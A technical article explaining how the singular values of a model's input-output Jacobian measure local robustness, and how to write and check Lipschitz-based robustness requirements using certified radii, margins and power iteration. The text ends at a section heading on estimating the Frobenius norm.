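# Singular values of the Jacobian as a measure and specification of model robustness

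## What the singular values of a Jacobian say about sensitivity

The input-output Jacobian of a machine-learning model is the matrix of partial derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one particular input. Its singular values are the factors by which the model stretches or shrinks small changes to that input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are small, a slight change to the input (sensor noise, a smudge on a photograph, a deliberate manipulation) changes the output only slightly, and engineers call the model locally robust. Researchers compute the singular values of a trained model to measure its robustness, and they include an upper limit on them in the requirements for a model that has not been trained yet.

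### From a model to a matrix

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of n numbers, x, and returns a list of m numbers, f(x). For example, a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, takes 784 brightness values and returns ten scores, one per digit. These scores are called logits. A further step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one.

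Now add a small perturbation e to the input. Each output f_c, taken alone, is an ordinary function of n variables, so Taylor's theorem applies:

f_c(x + e) = f_c(x) + Σ_i (∂f_c/∂x_i) e_i + terms of order |e|²

Stacking the m equations on top of one another gives the first-order approximation

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + J(x)e

where J(x), the Jacobian, has one row per output and one column per input. For the digit classifier it holds 7,840 derivatives. Halving the perturbation halves the linear term but cuts the neglected terms to roughly a quarter, which is why the linear part wins out when e is small enough. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, start from this expansion and draw the obvious conclusion: the larger the entries of J, the less stable the prediction.

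### A ball becomes an ellipsoid

The singular value decomposition makes the Jacobian's 7,840 derivatives easier to interpret. Any matrix J factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and Σ only stretches along the coordinate axes. Vᵀ maps the ball of all perturbations no longer than r to itself, Σ stretches the ball into an ellipsoid, and U rotates the ellipsoid. Its half-axes have lengths rσ₁, rσ₂ and so on, where the σs are the singular values in descending order. The columns of V, called the right-singular vectors, are the input directions that J maps onto those axes.

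For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. These perpendicular directions are its right-singular directions, with singular values 3 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 0.3 along (1, 1) and by 0.1 along (1, −1), so the disc of radius 0.1 becomes an ellipse with half-axes 0.3 and 0.1. Perturbations of the same length in other directions change the output by an amount between these two. If a perturbation e has components α_k along the right-singular vectors, the length of the output change is √(Σ α_k²σ_k²). A change of 0.1 in the first input alone has components of about 0.071 along each direction, and changes the output by about 0.22.

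In this example the singular values are also the eigenvalues, but only because the matrix is symmetric and both eigenvalues are positive. In general, eigenvalues don't measure sensitivity. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0) has only zero as an eigenvalue, yet it turns the perturbation (0, 0.1) into an output change of size 0.3. A Jacobian with ten rows and 784 columns has no eigenvalues, but it does have singular values. At most ten of them are non-zero, so at least 774 perpendicular directions of input change have no first-order effect on the scores.

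There are several ways to boil the list of singular values down to one number.

| Norm | Definition | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | the largest singular value | 3 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of the squared singular values | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Nuclear | sum of the singular values | 4 |

To first order, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which any perturbation can grow. The Frobenius norm is closer to an average. If every input receives independent noise with standard deviation s, the expected squared length of the output change is s² times the squared Frobenius norm. This norm is the easiest to compute by hand, since it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) in the example. The nuclear norm adds the singular values without squaring them, so small ones count relatively more than in the Frobenius norm.

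The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which never exceeds the nuclear norm, so driving the nuclear norm towards zero also drives the other two towards zero. The three norms can still rank models differently. A Jacobian with singular values √5 and √5 has the same Frobenius norm as the example and a higher nuclear norm (4.47 against 4), but its worst case is better because its spectral norm is lower (2.24 against 3).

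### Why small values suggest a robust classifier

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Its margin is that logit minus the next highest, and the prediction changes only when the margin falls to zero. If the Jacobian's singular values are small compared with the margin, then to first order a small perturbation cannot shift the logits enough to change the prediction. We can use the singular values and the margin to calculate a distance within which the prediction should hold.

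A singular value of 3 is large or small only relative to the margin. Doubling every logit doubles all the singular values and the margin, but changes no predictions.

A large singular value does not always threaten the decision. Suppose the two outputs of the example matrix are the logits of two classes. The perturbation along (1, 1) has the biggest effect on the output vector, but it raises both logits equally and so does not change the margin. The perturbation along (1, −1) has a third of the effect on the output vector but moves the margin by 0.14. Someone who knew only the spectral norm would have to allow for a shift of up to 0.42, which is a safe but rather pessimistic estimate.

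The worst direction matters because an attacker may search for it. An adversarial perturbation is a small input change chosen to alter the model's output as much as possible. Testing with random noise tends to underestimate its effect, because a random direction in 784 dimensions barely overlaps with any given singular vector. For any non-zero Jacobian of the digit classifier's shape, a perturbation in the worst direction moves the logits at least √(784/10), or almost nine, times as far as the root-mean-square distance for random noise of the same length.

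In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) observed this in ResNet-110, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A residual network is a chain of units, each of which adds its input to its output, and the team computed singular values for each unit rather than for the whole network. They compared adversarial perturbations, which change every pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's error, with random noise of the same size. In the third and last stage of the network, the random noise shrank, while the adversarial perturbations grew sharply towards the end of the stage, where fewer singular values exceeded 1 than earlier in the network.

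This is the opposite of what one would expect from counting the large singular values. The team attributed it to alignment. By the final unit, the adversarial perturbation pointed much more closely along the singular vector with the largest singular value, while the random one did not. The plots of perturbation size cover ten test images and this one network, so the result is more an illustration than a general law, but it is what we would expect from the geometry. It is also a reason to look at the largest singular value before the count or the average. Many of the singular values in these units were exactly 1 because each unit copies its input forward. When the team scaled the copy, the plateau at 1 moved to the scaling factor.

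### What the inference leaves out

The Jacobian is computed at one input and may be quite different at another. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, surveyed thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets and found that trained networks are more robust near the training data than away from it, as measured by the norm of the Jacobian. Small singular values on images close to the training data are therefore weak evidence of robustness on unfamiliar images.

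The approximation is also only first-order. The function cos(50x) has slope zero at x = 0, so its only singular value there is zero, but by x = 0.063 the function has dropped from 1 to −1.

Singular values measure changes by Euclidean length, but an attacker may be limited by a different measure of distance. The example matrix and the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) have the same singular values, and hence the same three norms, so no summary of the singular values can distinguish them. Yet they respond differently to some attacks. If the attacker may change a single input by 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.22 for the example matrix and 0.30 for the other. If the attacker may change every input by up to 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.42 for the example matrix and 0.32 for the other.

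*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) studies networks that stand in for physical simulations of nuclear cooling systems. It measures each input's influence on the whole output by the length of the corresponding column of the Jacobian. It argues that the damage an attack on a few inputs can do depends on how those lengths are spread across the inputs, not on their total. A model whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few inputs is easy to attack this way. Singular values also depend on the units of the input. Recoding pixel brightness from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 255 divides every singular value by 255 without making the model any safer.

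### From one point to a region

The Lipschitz constant bounds output changes across a whole region, not just near one point, and includes the effect of the higher-order terms that the Jacobian neglects. It is the smallest number L such that the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. It is called local if it covers a stated region and global if it covers all inputs. For a smooth function on a convex region, with Euclidean distances for both inputs and outputs, L equals the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the region. L can be no larger because each small step along the straight line from x to y changes the output by at most the step's length times the spectral norm at that point, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance from x to y.

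The region must be convex so that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. On a region made of two separate pieces, a function could be constant on each piece and still take very different values on the two. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states the convexity condition for functions with a single output.

Many networks are not smooth because their most common building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, which leaves a kink at zero where it has no derivative. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) use a generalised Jacobian, which at a kink is the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. They prove that the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm found in those sets, for functions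 with many outputs and for any choice of distance. A weighted average of matrices cannot have a larger norm than the largest among them, so the search for the maximum can ignore the kinks, as *LipBaB* (2021) points out.

Software can return the wrong slope for a network with ReLUs. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the function x written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the programming library PyTorch returns 2 at zero because it sets the derivative of the ReLU there to 0. They also show that networks open to this error make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings.

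### Inputs, parameters and other kinds of model

A model also has a Jacobian with respect to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is easy to confuse with the Jacobian with respect to its input. In the model f(x) = wx, the derivative with respect to the input is w and the derivative with respect to the parameter is x. If w = 0.01 and x = 1,000, a small change in the input changes the output by a hundredth as much, while a small change in the weight changes it by a thousand times as much. Input sensitivity concerns noise and attacks on a finished model, whereas parameter sensitivity helps determine whether the training loss stays low when the weights shift a little, which researchers call the flatness of the minimum.

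Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, use singular values to connect flat minima with robustness to input noise. They show that for any input perturbation of length γ, some weight change has the same effect, and its length is at most γ times the largest singular value of the input Jacobian divided by the smallest singular value of the parameter Jacobian (taking the largest such ratio over the dataset). A model whose input Jacobian has small singular values therefore needs a smaller flat region around its weights to be stable against the same input noise. The result relies on a Taylor expansion and gives only a weak guarantee when the smallest singular value of the parameter Jacobian is close to zero, so finding a flat minimum does not replace checking the input Jacobian.

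The same calculation works for any differentiable function, not just neural networks, and Hoffman and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to any parameterised function. In linear regression, the Jacobian is the matrix of coefficients, which is the same at every input. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum w·x into a probability p, and its Jacobian has one singular value, equal to p(1 − p) times the length of w. With w = (3, 4), the singular value is 1.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.99.

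*Synaptic balancing* (2021) applies the idea to recurrent networks, which take their own earlier activity as input. It defines sensitivity as the first-order size of the response to small random noise, averaged over the states the network visits during a task, and robustness as the reciprocal of sensitivity. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) uses the same formula for a language model, adding the noise to the vectors that represent the words because words themselves cannot change by small amounts.

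Image generators can be sensitive to changes in some directions and insensitive to changes in others. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that move a point of random noise step by step to a finished image, and assumes that realistic images form a thin curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. It proves, for an idealised version of the model, that small changes to the path die out if they point away from the surface and survive if they run along it. The singular values for directions away from the surface shrink to zero, while the changes that survive along it allow the generator to produce different pictures.

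The method does not apply to decision trees. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds and jumps at them, so its Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, even though a tiny step across a threshold can reverse the prediction.

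## Writing the requirement: which quantity, where, and how small

A requirement to keep the singular values small is checkable only if it specifies which singular values, for which outputs and inputs, at which points, and below what number. These choices matter because a model can satisfy some versions of the requirement without becoming more robust, and a safe model can fail others.

### Which number to limit

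The largest singular value is the natural choice if somebody may attack the model, because it limits the first-order growth of every perturbation. The Frobenius norm suits random noise, whose average effect it measures, and it is easier to compute. Limiting the Frobenius norm also limits the largest singular value, but it can be stricter than necessary. A Jacobian with ten singular values of 1 amplifies nothing, yet its Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16, so a Frobenius limit of 1 would rule it out. Limits on the whole spectrum make sense when the model should respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others, as an image generator should, but the requirement must also name those directions.

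Limiting the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, does not limit sensitivity. If we multiply a Jacobian by 1,000, every perturbation has a thousand times the effect, but the condition number stays the same. The matrix with rows (1000, 0) and (0, 1000) has the best possible condition number, 1, while the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has a condition number of 3 even though it amplifies perturbations far less. Numerical analysts use the condition number to measure stability, and for an invertible linear model it bounds relative error. With a condition number of 3, a 1% change in the input changes the output by at most 3%.

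Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, point out two more defects of the condition number. It is 1 for any matrix with only one non-zero singular value, whatever the size of that value. It is also discontinuous. For singular values 1 and t it equals 1/t, which grows without limit as t shrinks, but it drops to 1 when t reaches zero. They work with the weight matrices of single layers rather than the input-output Jacobian, and they train with a substitute penalty that is zero only when all the singular values are equal. On MNIST digits with heavy added noise, the penalty reduced the first layer's condition number from 43 to 9, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 62.5%. Two stronger settings of the penalty gave almost the same condition number (1.45 and 1.53) but accuracies of 74.3% and 84.3%, so the condition number alone does not explain the higher accuracy of the second.

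### Which output, and in what units

For a classifier, the logits are usually the right output. The softmax preserves their order, so the logits already determine the predicted class, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) therefore considers only the part of the network before the softmax. Probabilities are easier to explain to a user, but their derivatives become small when the model is confident, as in the logistic regression described earlier. The training loss is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row and takes little compute. However, the loss depends on the correct label, which is unavailable once the model is in use, and for the usual cross-entropy loss the Jacobian is also close to zero wherever the model is confidently right. For a model that steers something, such as a drone controller, the output has a physical meaning, so an engineer can choose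 a limit directly.

The requirement must also fix the scale of the inputs, or a developer could meet it by rescaling the pixel values. When the inputs have different units, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, one sensible convention is to divide each input by the size of change the model should tolerate. A perturbation of length 1 then means roughly the same thing in every direction. If the threat is a small change to every pixel at once, rather than a change of limited Euclidean length, the requirement needs a different matrix norm.

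### One point, a neighbourhood or every input

A limit on the Jacobian at each test image takes the least computation to check, but it covers only those images. To cover nearby points as well, the requirement can limit the local Lipschitz constant over a ball around each image. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that such balls cover the input space only sparsely, and that a deployed network will very probably receive inputs outside all of them. They instead study global requirements, which apply to the whole input domain. For an image classifier, that domain is every possible setting of the pixels.

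We cannot get a global requirement by applying a local one everywhere. Suppose we require any two images within distance r of each other to receive the same class. Any two images can be connected by a chain of images in which each step is at most r, so all images must receive the same class, and only a constant classifier meets the requirement. Boetius and Leue describe several alternatives. One is to limit how much the scores may change within distance r. Another is to give the classifier an extra output meaning "not robust here", which it can use near its decision boundaries and on images of pure noise. A Lipschitz condition also avoids the problem. In each case a checker has to compare two runs of the network, because neither input comes with a known answer.

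The drawback of a global limit is that a model can fail because its slope is too steep at a single point in the domain, even if that point is an image no camera would produce.

### Average or worst case, target or limit

A requirement can average over the directions of the perturbation, over the test inputs, or over both. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) show how averaging over directions can make a network look more robust than it is. They measure a robustness property by the share of inputs for which it provably holds, the share for which an attack fails to break it, or the share of random perturbations that leave it intact. Under random perturbations, their networks scored 100% for one property and over 98% for another. They considered these scores deceptively high, because random sampling misses the harder cases,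 and left the experiments out of their detailed discussion. Averaging over inputs has a similar weakness, since a low mean singular value can hide a few very sensitive inputs. It is therefore safer to state the share of inputs that must meet the limit.

Whoever writes the requirement must also decide whether the number will serve as a reported measure, a training penalty or a hard limit. A reported measure lets a buyer compare finished models but doesn't improve them. A training penalty pushes the number down but competes with the classification loss. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit, that weights trained with a penalty approach the permitted set but aren't guaranteed to reach it. A hard limit gives that guarantee but leaves fewer functions for the network to learn. These uses can be combined, for example by training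 with a penalty and then rejecting any model that fails a separate check.

### Classification, standard and Lipschitz robustness

Casadio and colleagues compare the properties that common training methods optimize for, whether or not users state them. Each property is a statement about all inputs x within a distance ε of a known input x̂.

| Property | What must hold for every such x |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | the correct class has the highest score |
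| Standard robustness | the output differs from f(x̂) by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the output differs from f(x̂) by at most L times the distance from x to x̂ |

Classification robustness gives no gradient to train on, because the predicted class changes in jumps. A fourth property, strong classification robustness, avoids this problem by requiring the probability of the correct class to stay above a threshold. If the threshold is above one half, no other class can have a higher probability, so strong classification robustness implies classification robustness.

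Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since x is never further than ε from x̂. The converse fails because an output can stay within δ of its value at x̂ but change so sharply near x̂ that it violates the Lipschitz inequality for any given L. Lipschitz robustness is also the property most closely related to the singular values. Letting x approach x̂ in the inequality shows that the largest singular value of the Jacobian at x̂ is at most L (for Euclidean distances). Lipschitz robustness is slightly weaker than a limit on the local Lipschitz constant, because it compares each point only with the centre of the ball.

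Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a badly written 7 that a network recognises with 51% probability. If a little noise raises that probability to 91%, the output changes a lot but the class stays the same, so only standard robustness is violated. If the noise lowers it to 49% and the network now answers 9, the output barely changes but the class does, so only classification robustness is violated. They prefer standard robustness because they think a doubtful image should be able to change class.

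The team trained small two-layer networks on greyscale images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and on German traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained one network normally and each of the others with an extra loss term for one of the properties. They then ran a verifier called Marabou on 200 test images per dataset, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images for which each property held.

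| Property verified | Images | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Clothing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Classification | Signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard | Clothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Standard | Signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

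Training for Lipschitz robustness produced more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. Casadio and colleagues conclude that to verify standard robustness, one should train for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property. Accuracy changed little. In slightly larger versions of the networks, Lipschitz training lowered accuracy on clothing from 88.2% to 86.6% and raised it on signs from 92.4% to 93.1%.

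The settings make the result look stronger than it is, though. The team used L = 10 and δ = 10. With ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness would keep the output within 1 of its starting value, but the standard property they verified allowed a change of up to 10. A network could therefore fall far short of the Lipschitz training target and still pass. The row of zeros is also hard to interpret, since the team says that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou.

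Even the clothing network that passed the standard test on every image kept the correct class on only 34% of them. With δ = 10, the winning score can fall by 10 while a rival rises by 10, so the property guarantees the class only where the margin exceeds 20. A limit on output change protects a decision only in combination with a margin. A margin also helps us interpret Lipschitz robustness, which Casadio and colleagues consider the most desirable of the properties but the hardest to understand. They ask what it means to let the output probabilities move by no more than twice the distance between two images. That limit means very little on its own, but given a margin we can convert L into a safe distance.

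### From a safe distance to a limit on L

Suppose a classifier picks class y at input x with margin m, and its logits have Lipschitz constant L for Euclidean distances. Let u be the change in the logits caused by adding a perturbation e to x.

1. By the definition of L, the length of u is at most L|e|.
2. The lead of class y over another class j changes by u_y − u_j. This is the dot product of u with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 times the length of u.
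3. The lead started at m or more, so it is still at least m − √2 L|e|.

The prediction therefore cannot change as long as |e| is less than

r = m / (√2 L)

This is the certified radius, which Tsuzuku and colleagues derived in 2018. Luo and colleagues reach it by showing that the margin function has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 L. If L holds only within a ball around x, the certificate cannot extend beyond that ball. For other distances, Brau and colleagues replace √2 with 2^(1/q), where q depends on the distance. If an attacker may change every input by up to a fixed amount, the divisor becomes 2L, with L measured in that same distance.

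Turned round, the formula gives the threshold that the requirement needs. To guarantee a radius r at margin m, L must satisfy

L ≤ m / (√2 r)

The factor of √2 is easy to omit. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) gives the robustness condition for two logits as εK < |f₁ − f₂|, where K is a Lipschitz constant and ε the radius. This is correct if K bounds the change in the gap between the two logits. Using the spectral norm of the full Jacobian as K could give a certified radius up to 41% too large.

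### A robust model that fails the requirement

If the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the Jacobian of a linear model, then L = 3 everywhere because the Jacobian is constant. At an input where the first logit leads the second by 0.6, the certified radius is 0.6/(3√2), or about 0.141.

The true distance to the decision boundary is three times as long. The gradient of the gap between the logits is the difference between the two rows, (1, −1), which has length √2. The shortest perturbation that closes a gap of 0.6 therefore has length 0.6/√2, or about 0.424.

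Suppose a customer requires a safe radius of 0.2. By the formula, L must be at most 0.6/(0.2√2), or 2.12. The model has L = 3, so it fails, even though no perturbation shorter than 0.424 can change its answer. It fails because the singular value of 3 belongs to the direction that raises both logits equally, while the direction that can change the decision, (1, −1), has a singular value of only 1.

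However, the limit is reasonable. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has the same singular values, 3 and 1, but it sends (1, −1) to (3, −3), so the most amplified direction now changes only the gap. With the same margin of 0.6, the true distance to the boundary is exactly 0.141. Because both models have the same singular values, a requirement based only on those values has to be strict enough for the worse model.

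A sharper requirement limits the slope of the difference between the winning logit and each rival. Brau and colleagues trace this version to a theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko. In the first model that slope is √2, and dividing the margin by it gives the true distance to the boundary, 0.424. With more classes, each rival needs a separate limit, which takes some extra computation. For a curved function, the certified distance is usually still an underestimate, because the calculation uses the steepest slope in the region for the whole path to the boundary. Brau and colleagues also describe classifiers with a score designed to equal the distance to the decision boundary, and for these the certified distance is exact.

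### The rescaling problem

A developer could make the failing model meet the absolute limit of L < 2.12 by halving all its logits, but this would leave the model exactly as robust as before. The singular values would fall to 1.5 and 0.5, and the margin would also halve, to 0.3. The certified radius, 0.3/(1.5√2), would still be 0.141, and the true distance would still be 0.424.

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derive the same result for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They simplify the network by removing its ReLUs, which leaves the logits as a product AXW, where A mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, X holds the features, and W is the product of all the layers' weights. An attack that adds ΔX to the features changes the logits by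 AΔXW. Replacing W with αW multiplies both this change and every margin by α, so their ratio stays the same. The largest singular value of W is also multiplied by α, so a small α lowers a penalty on it without making the network more robust.

Mafi and colleagues conclude that an optimiser would drive α towards zero. That seems too strong, because the ordinary classification loss rewards large margins, which pushes α away from zero. They instead penalise the change in the model's output under the worst perturbation, but this penalty also vanishes as the weights shrink, so it too depends on the classification loss to keep the margins large. The penalty raised accuracy under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora, a standard citation dataset, but by only two points on the larger PubMed dataset.

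Temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained model by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) show in *LiST* that this divides the margin and L by the same constant and leaves the certified radius unchanged. They argue that gaining robustness requires constraining L during training. If L cannot grow, the network cannot enlarge its margin by scaling up its logits and has to move its decision boundary away from the data. Their experiments support the claim that limiting L during training does more than rescale the logits. A network with L fixed at 1 needed its logits multiplied by about 1.85 to match confidence to accuracy, while among networks trained under various limits, the best match came at an L of about 32. If the limit only changed the scale, the two numbers would agree. They attribute the difference mainly to the lower accuracy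 of the network with L = 1.

Using probabilities instead of logits does not solve the problem, because a model can still meet the requirement by rescaling its logits, now in the opposite direction. In the linear example, the gradient of the winning probability has length 0.32. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the model so confident that this length falls to 0.035. Overconfidence therefore makes the requirement easier to meet, although the distance to the boundary is still 0.424.

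A limit on the margin alone is no better, because a larger gap between the logits does not necessarily put an input further from the decision boundary, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out. Brau and colleagues plot a case in which ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 photograph, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 by the formula.

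So the requirement has to tie L and the margin together. One way is to fix the margin. For example, the requirement might be an L of at most 2.12 and a margin of at least 0.6 on a stated share of the test inputs, so that halving the logits breaks the margin condition. Designers of networks with a built-in limit usually do the reverse, fixing L at 1 and training for a margin of at least √2 r. The other way is to cap the ratio of L to the margin at 1/(√2 r), which is 3.54 for a radius of 0.2. The example model has a ratio of 5 before and after the halving, so it fails both times. That result is still too harsh on this model, but the developer cannot change it by rescaling the logits.

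A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that a model which is confidently wrong at some input will stay wrong throughout the certified radius. The requirement should therefore count only inputs that the model classifies correctly. For an image classifier, using pixel values between 0 and 1 and Euclidean distance, it might require that at least 60% of the test images receive the correct label and have a ratio of L to margin of at most 3.54, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits over the ball of radius 0.2 around the image. The 60% is a minimum certified robust accuracy, and the customer should set it according to how much ordinary accuracy they are willing to give up.

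## Measuring the singular values of a trained model

To check a trained model against a limit on its singular values, an engineer needs either its Jacobian at each test input or a way to multiply vectors by that Jacobian. Multiplying often takes much less computation than building the matrix, and is sufficient for finding the largest singular values and estimating the Frobenius norm.

### Multiplying by the Jacobian without building it

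Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule to every elementary step of a program as the program runs. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the example ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at the point (2, 5). In forward mode, the software carries two numbers through each step, the value and its rate of change along a chosen direction. Along (1, 0), where only x₁ changes, the logarithm contributes 1/2, the product contributes 5 and the sine contributes nothing, so the rate of change is 5.5. In reverse mode, the software runs the function first, stores the intermediate values, and then works back from the output to the inputs. One backward pass gives both partial derivatives, 5.5 and about 1.72.

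A forward pass that starts from an input vector v gives Jv, and a backward pass that starts from an output vector u gives Jᵀu, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) writes the Jacobian of a ReLU network as a product of the layers' weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between each pair to mark which ReLUs let their input through. The software can therefore compute both products without computing J itself. For Jv, it multiplies v by the first weight matrix, sets the entries for the inactive ReLUs to zero, and moves on to the next layer. For Jᵀu, it goes through the transposed matrices in the opposite order.

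According to the documentation for JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, computing either product takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function, including the evaluation itself. Each further product Jv at the same input takes only about as much computation as one evaluation. The memory needed for forward mode does not grow with the network's depth, whereas reverse mode needs more memory for deeper networks because of the stored values.

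Someone who can see only a model's outputs can approximate Jv by (f(x + hv) − f(x))/h for small h. This takes two evaluations of the model, but no similar method approximates Jᵀu with so few.

### When to build the whole matrix

Starting from a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, a backward pass gives one row of J and a forward pass gives one column. The digit classifier's Jacobian therefore takes ten backward passes or 784 forward passes. According to the survey, each pass takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. At the typical rate, computing J by rows takes as much computation as 20 to 30 evaluations, and computing it by columns takes as much as roughly 1,600 to 2,400. Running the passes as a batch saves more time. In a JAX documentation example with a tiny model, 128 backward passes took 70.5 milliseconds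 one at a time and 3.5 milliseconds as a batch.

Any linear-algebra library can then compute the singular values of the ten-by-784 matrix J. Another way is to take the square roots of the eigenvalues of the ten-by-ten matrix JJᵀ. For example, if J has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then JJᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the singular values of J are 3 and 1. This method is less accurate for the smallest singular values, but that hardly matters when the requirement is an upper limit.

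There is little reason to estimate the singular values when a model has only ten outputs. Estimating them makes sense for larger models, such as classifiers for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. These networks usually receive images as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so one Jacobian has about 150 million entries, fills 600 megabytes in 32-bit precision, and takes 1,000 backward passes. Estimation also makes sense for models that turn images into images, because both dimensions of the Jacobian are large.

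### Power iteration

The standard method for the largest singular value alternates between the two products:

1. Choose a random input vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Jv. Its length is the current estimate of the largest singular value. Divide Jv by its length to get u.
3. Compute Jᵀu and divide it by its length to get a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Here is the method on the example matrix, starting from (1, 0).

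| Round | v | Jv | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.236 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (2.186, 2.030) | 2.984 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (2.130, 2.112) | 2.9998 |

Before the rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along each right-singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. The component along (1, 1) therefore grows by a factor of nine relative to the one along (1, −1), and v turns towards (1, 1). The estimates approach 3 from below because no vector of length 1 can produce an output longer than the largest singular value. So an engineer who stops too early will underestimate that value, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

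Convergence is slow when the top two singular values are close. If they were 3 and 2.97, each round would shrink the component along the second direction by only 2% relative to the component along the first, and a tenfold reduction would take about 115 rounds. The estimated singular value would still be accurate, since any mixture of the two directions gives a value between 2.97 and 3, but the estimated direction may be far from the correct one. Roth and colleagues assume that the largest singular value is distinct because rounding errors make exact ties unlikely.

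An unlucky starting vector is a worse problem. For the example matrix, an estimate that starts from (1, −1) stays at 1 forever. A random start will almost never be that bad, but it can be nearly perpendicular to the top direction. If the top two singular values are 3 and 2.5, and the starting vector has a thousand times as much of the second direction as of the first, the estimate after ten rounds is only 2.501, and it is changing so slowly that many stopping rules would accept it. A random start is at least this lopsided about six times in 10,000. Such rare errors have a negligible effect on an average, but MNIST has 10,000 test images, and the reported maximum may depend on one of them. Repeating the calculation from a second random start reduces this risk and takes little compute.

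### Several singular values at once

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest. Lanczos methods keep the earlier ones and make each new vector perpendicular to them, which yields several singular values from the same products. On the example matrix, again starting from (1, 0), the steps are:

1. J(1, 0) = (2, 1), which has length 2.236. Call its direction u₁.
2. Jᵀu₁ = (2.236, 1.789). Removing the part along (1, 0) leaves a vector of length 1.789 in the new direction (0, 1).
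3. J(0, 1) = (1, 2). Its part along u₁ has length 1.789, and removing that part leaves a vector of length 1.342.

These lengths form a small matrix with rows (2.236, 1.789) and (0, 1.342), whose singular values are 3 and 1. With the same three products, power iteration reaches only 2.984 for the largest. The values 3 and 1 are exact because the method's two steps cover every direction in the plane. For a large Jacobian, the method usually finds the largest singular values well before it has covered every direction, and its estimates also approach them from below.

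Lanczos needs memory to store its vectors. Rounding errors gradually make these vectors less perpendicular, which can produce false duplicates of a singular value, so good library routines correct the vectors as they run. For a classifier with ten outputs, Lanczos needs at most ten steps, but those ten steps take about as much computation as building the full Jacobian.

### Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors

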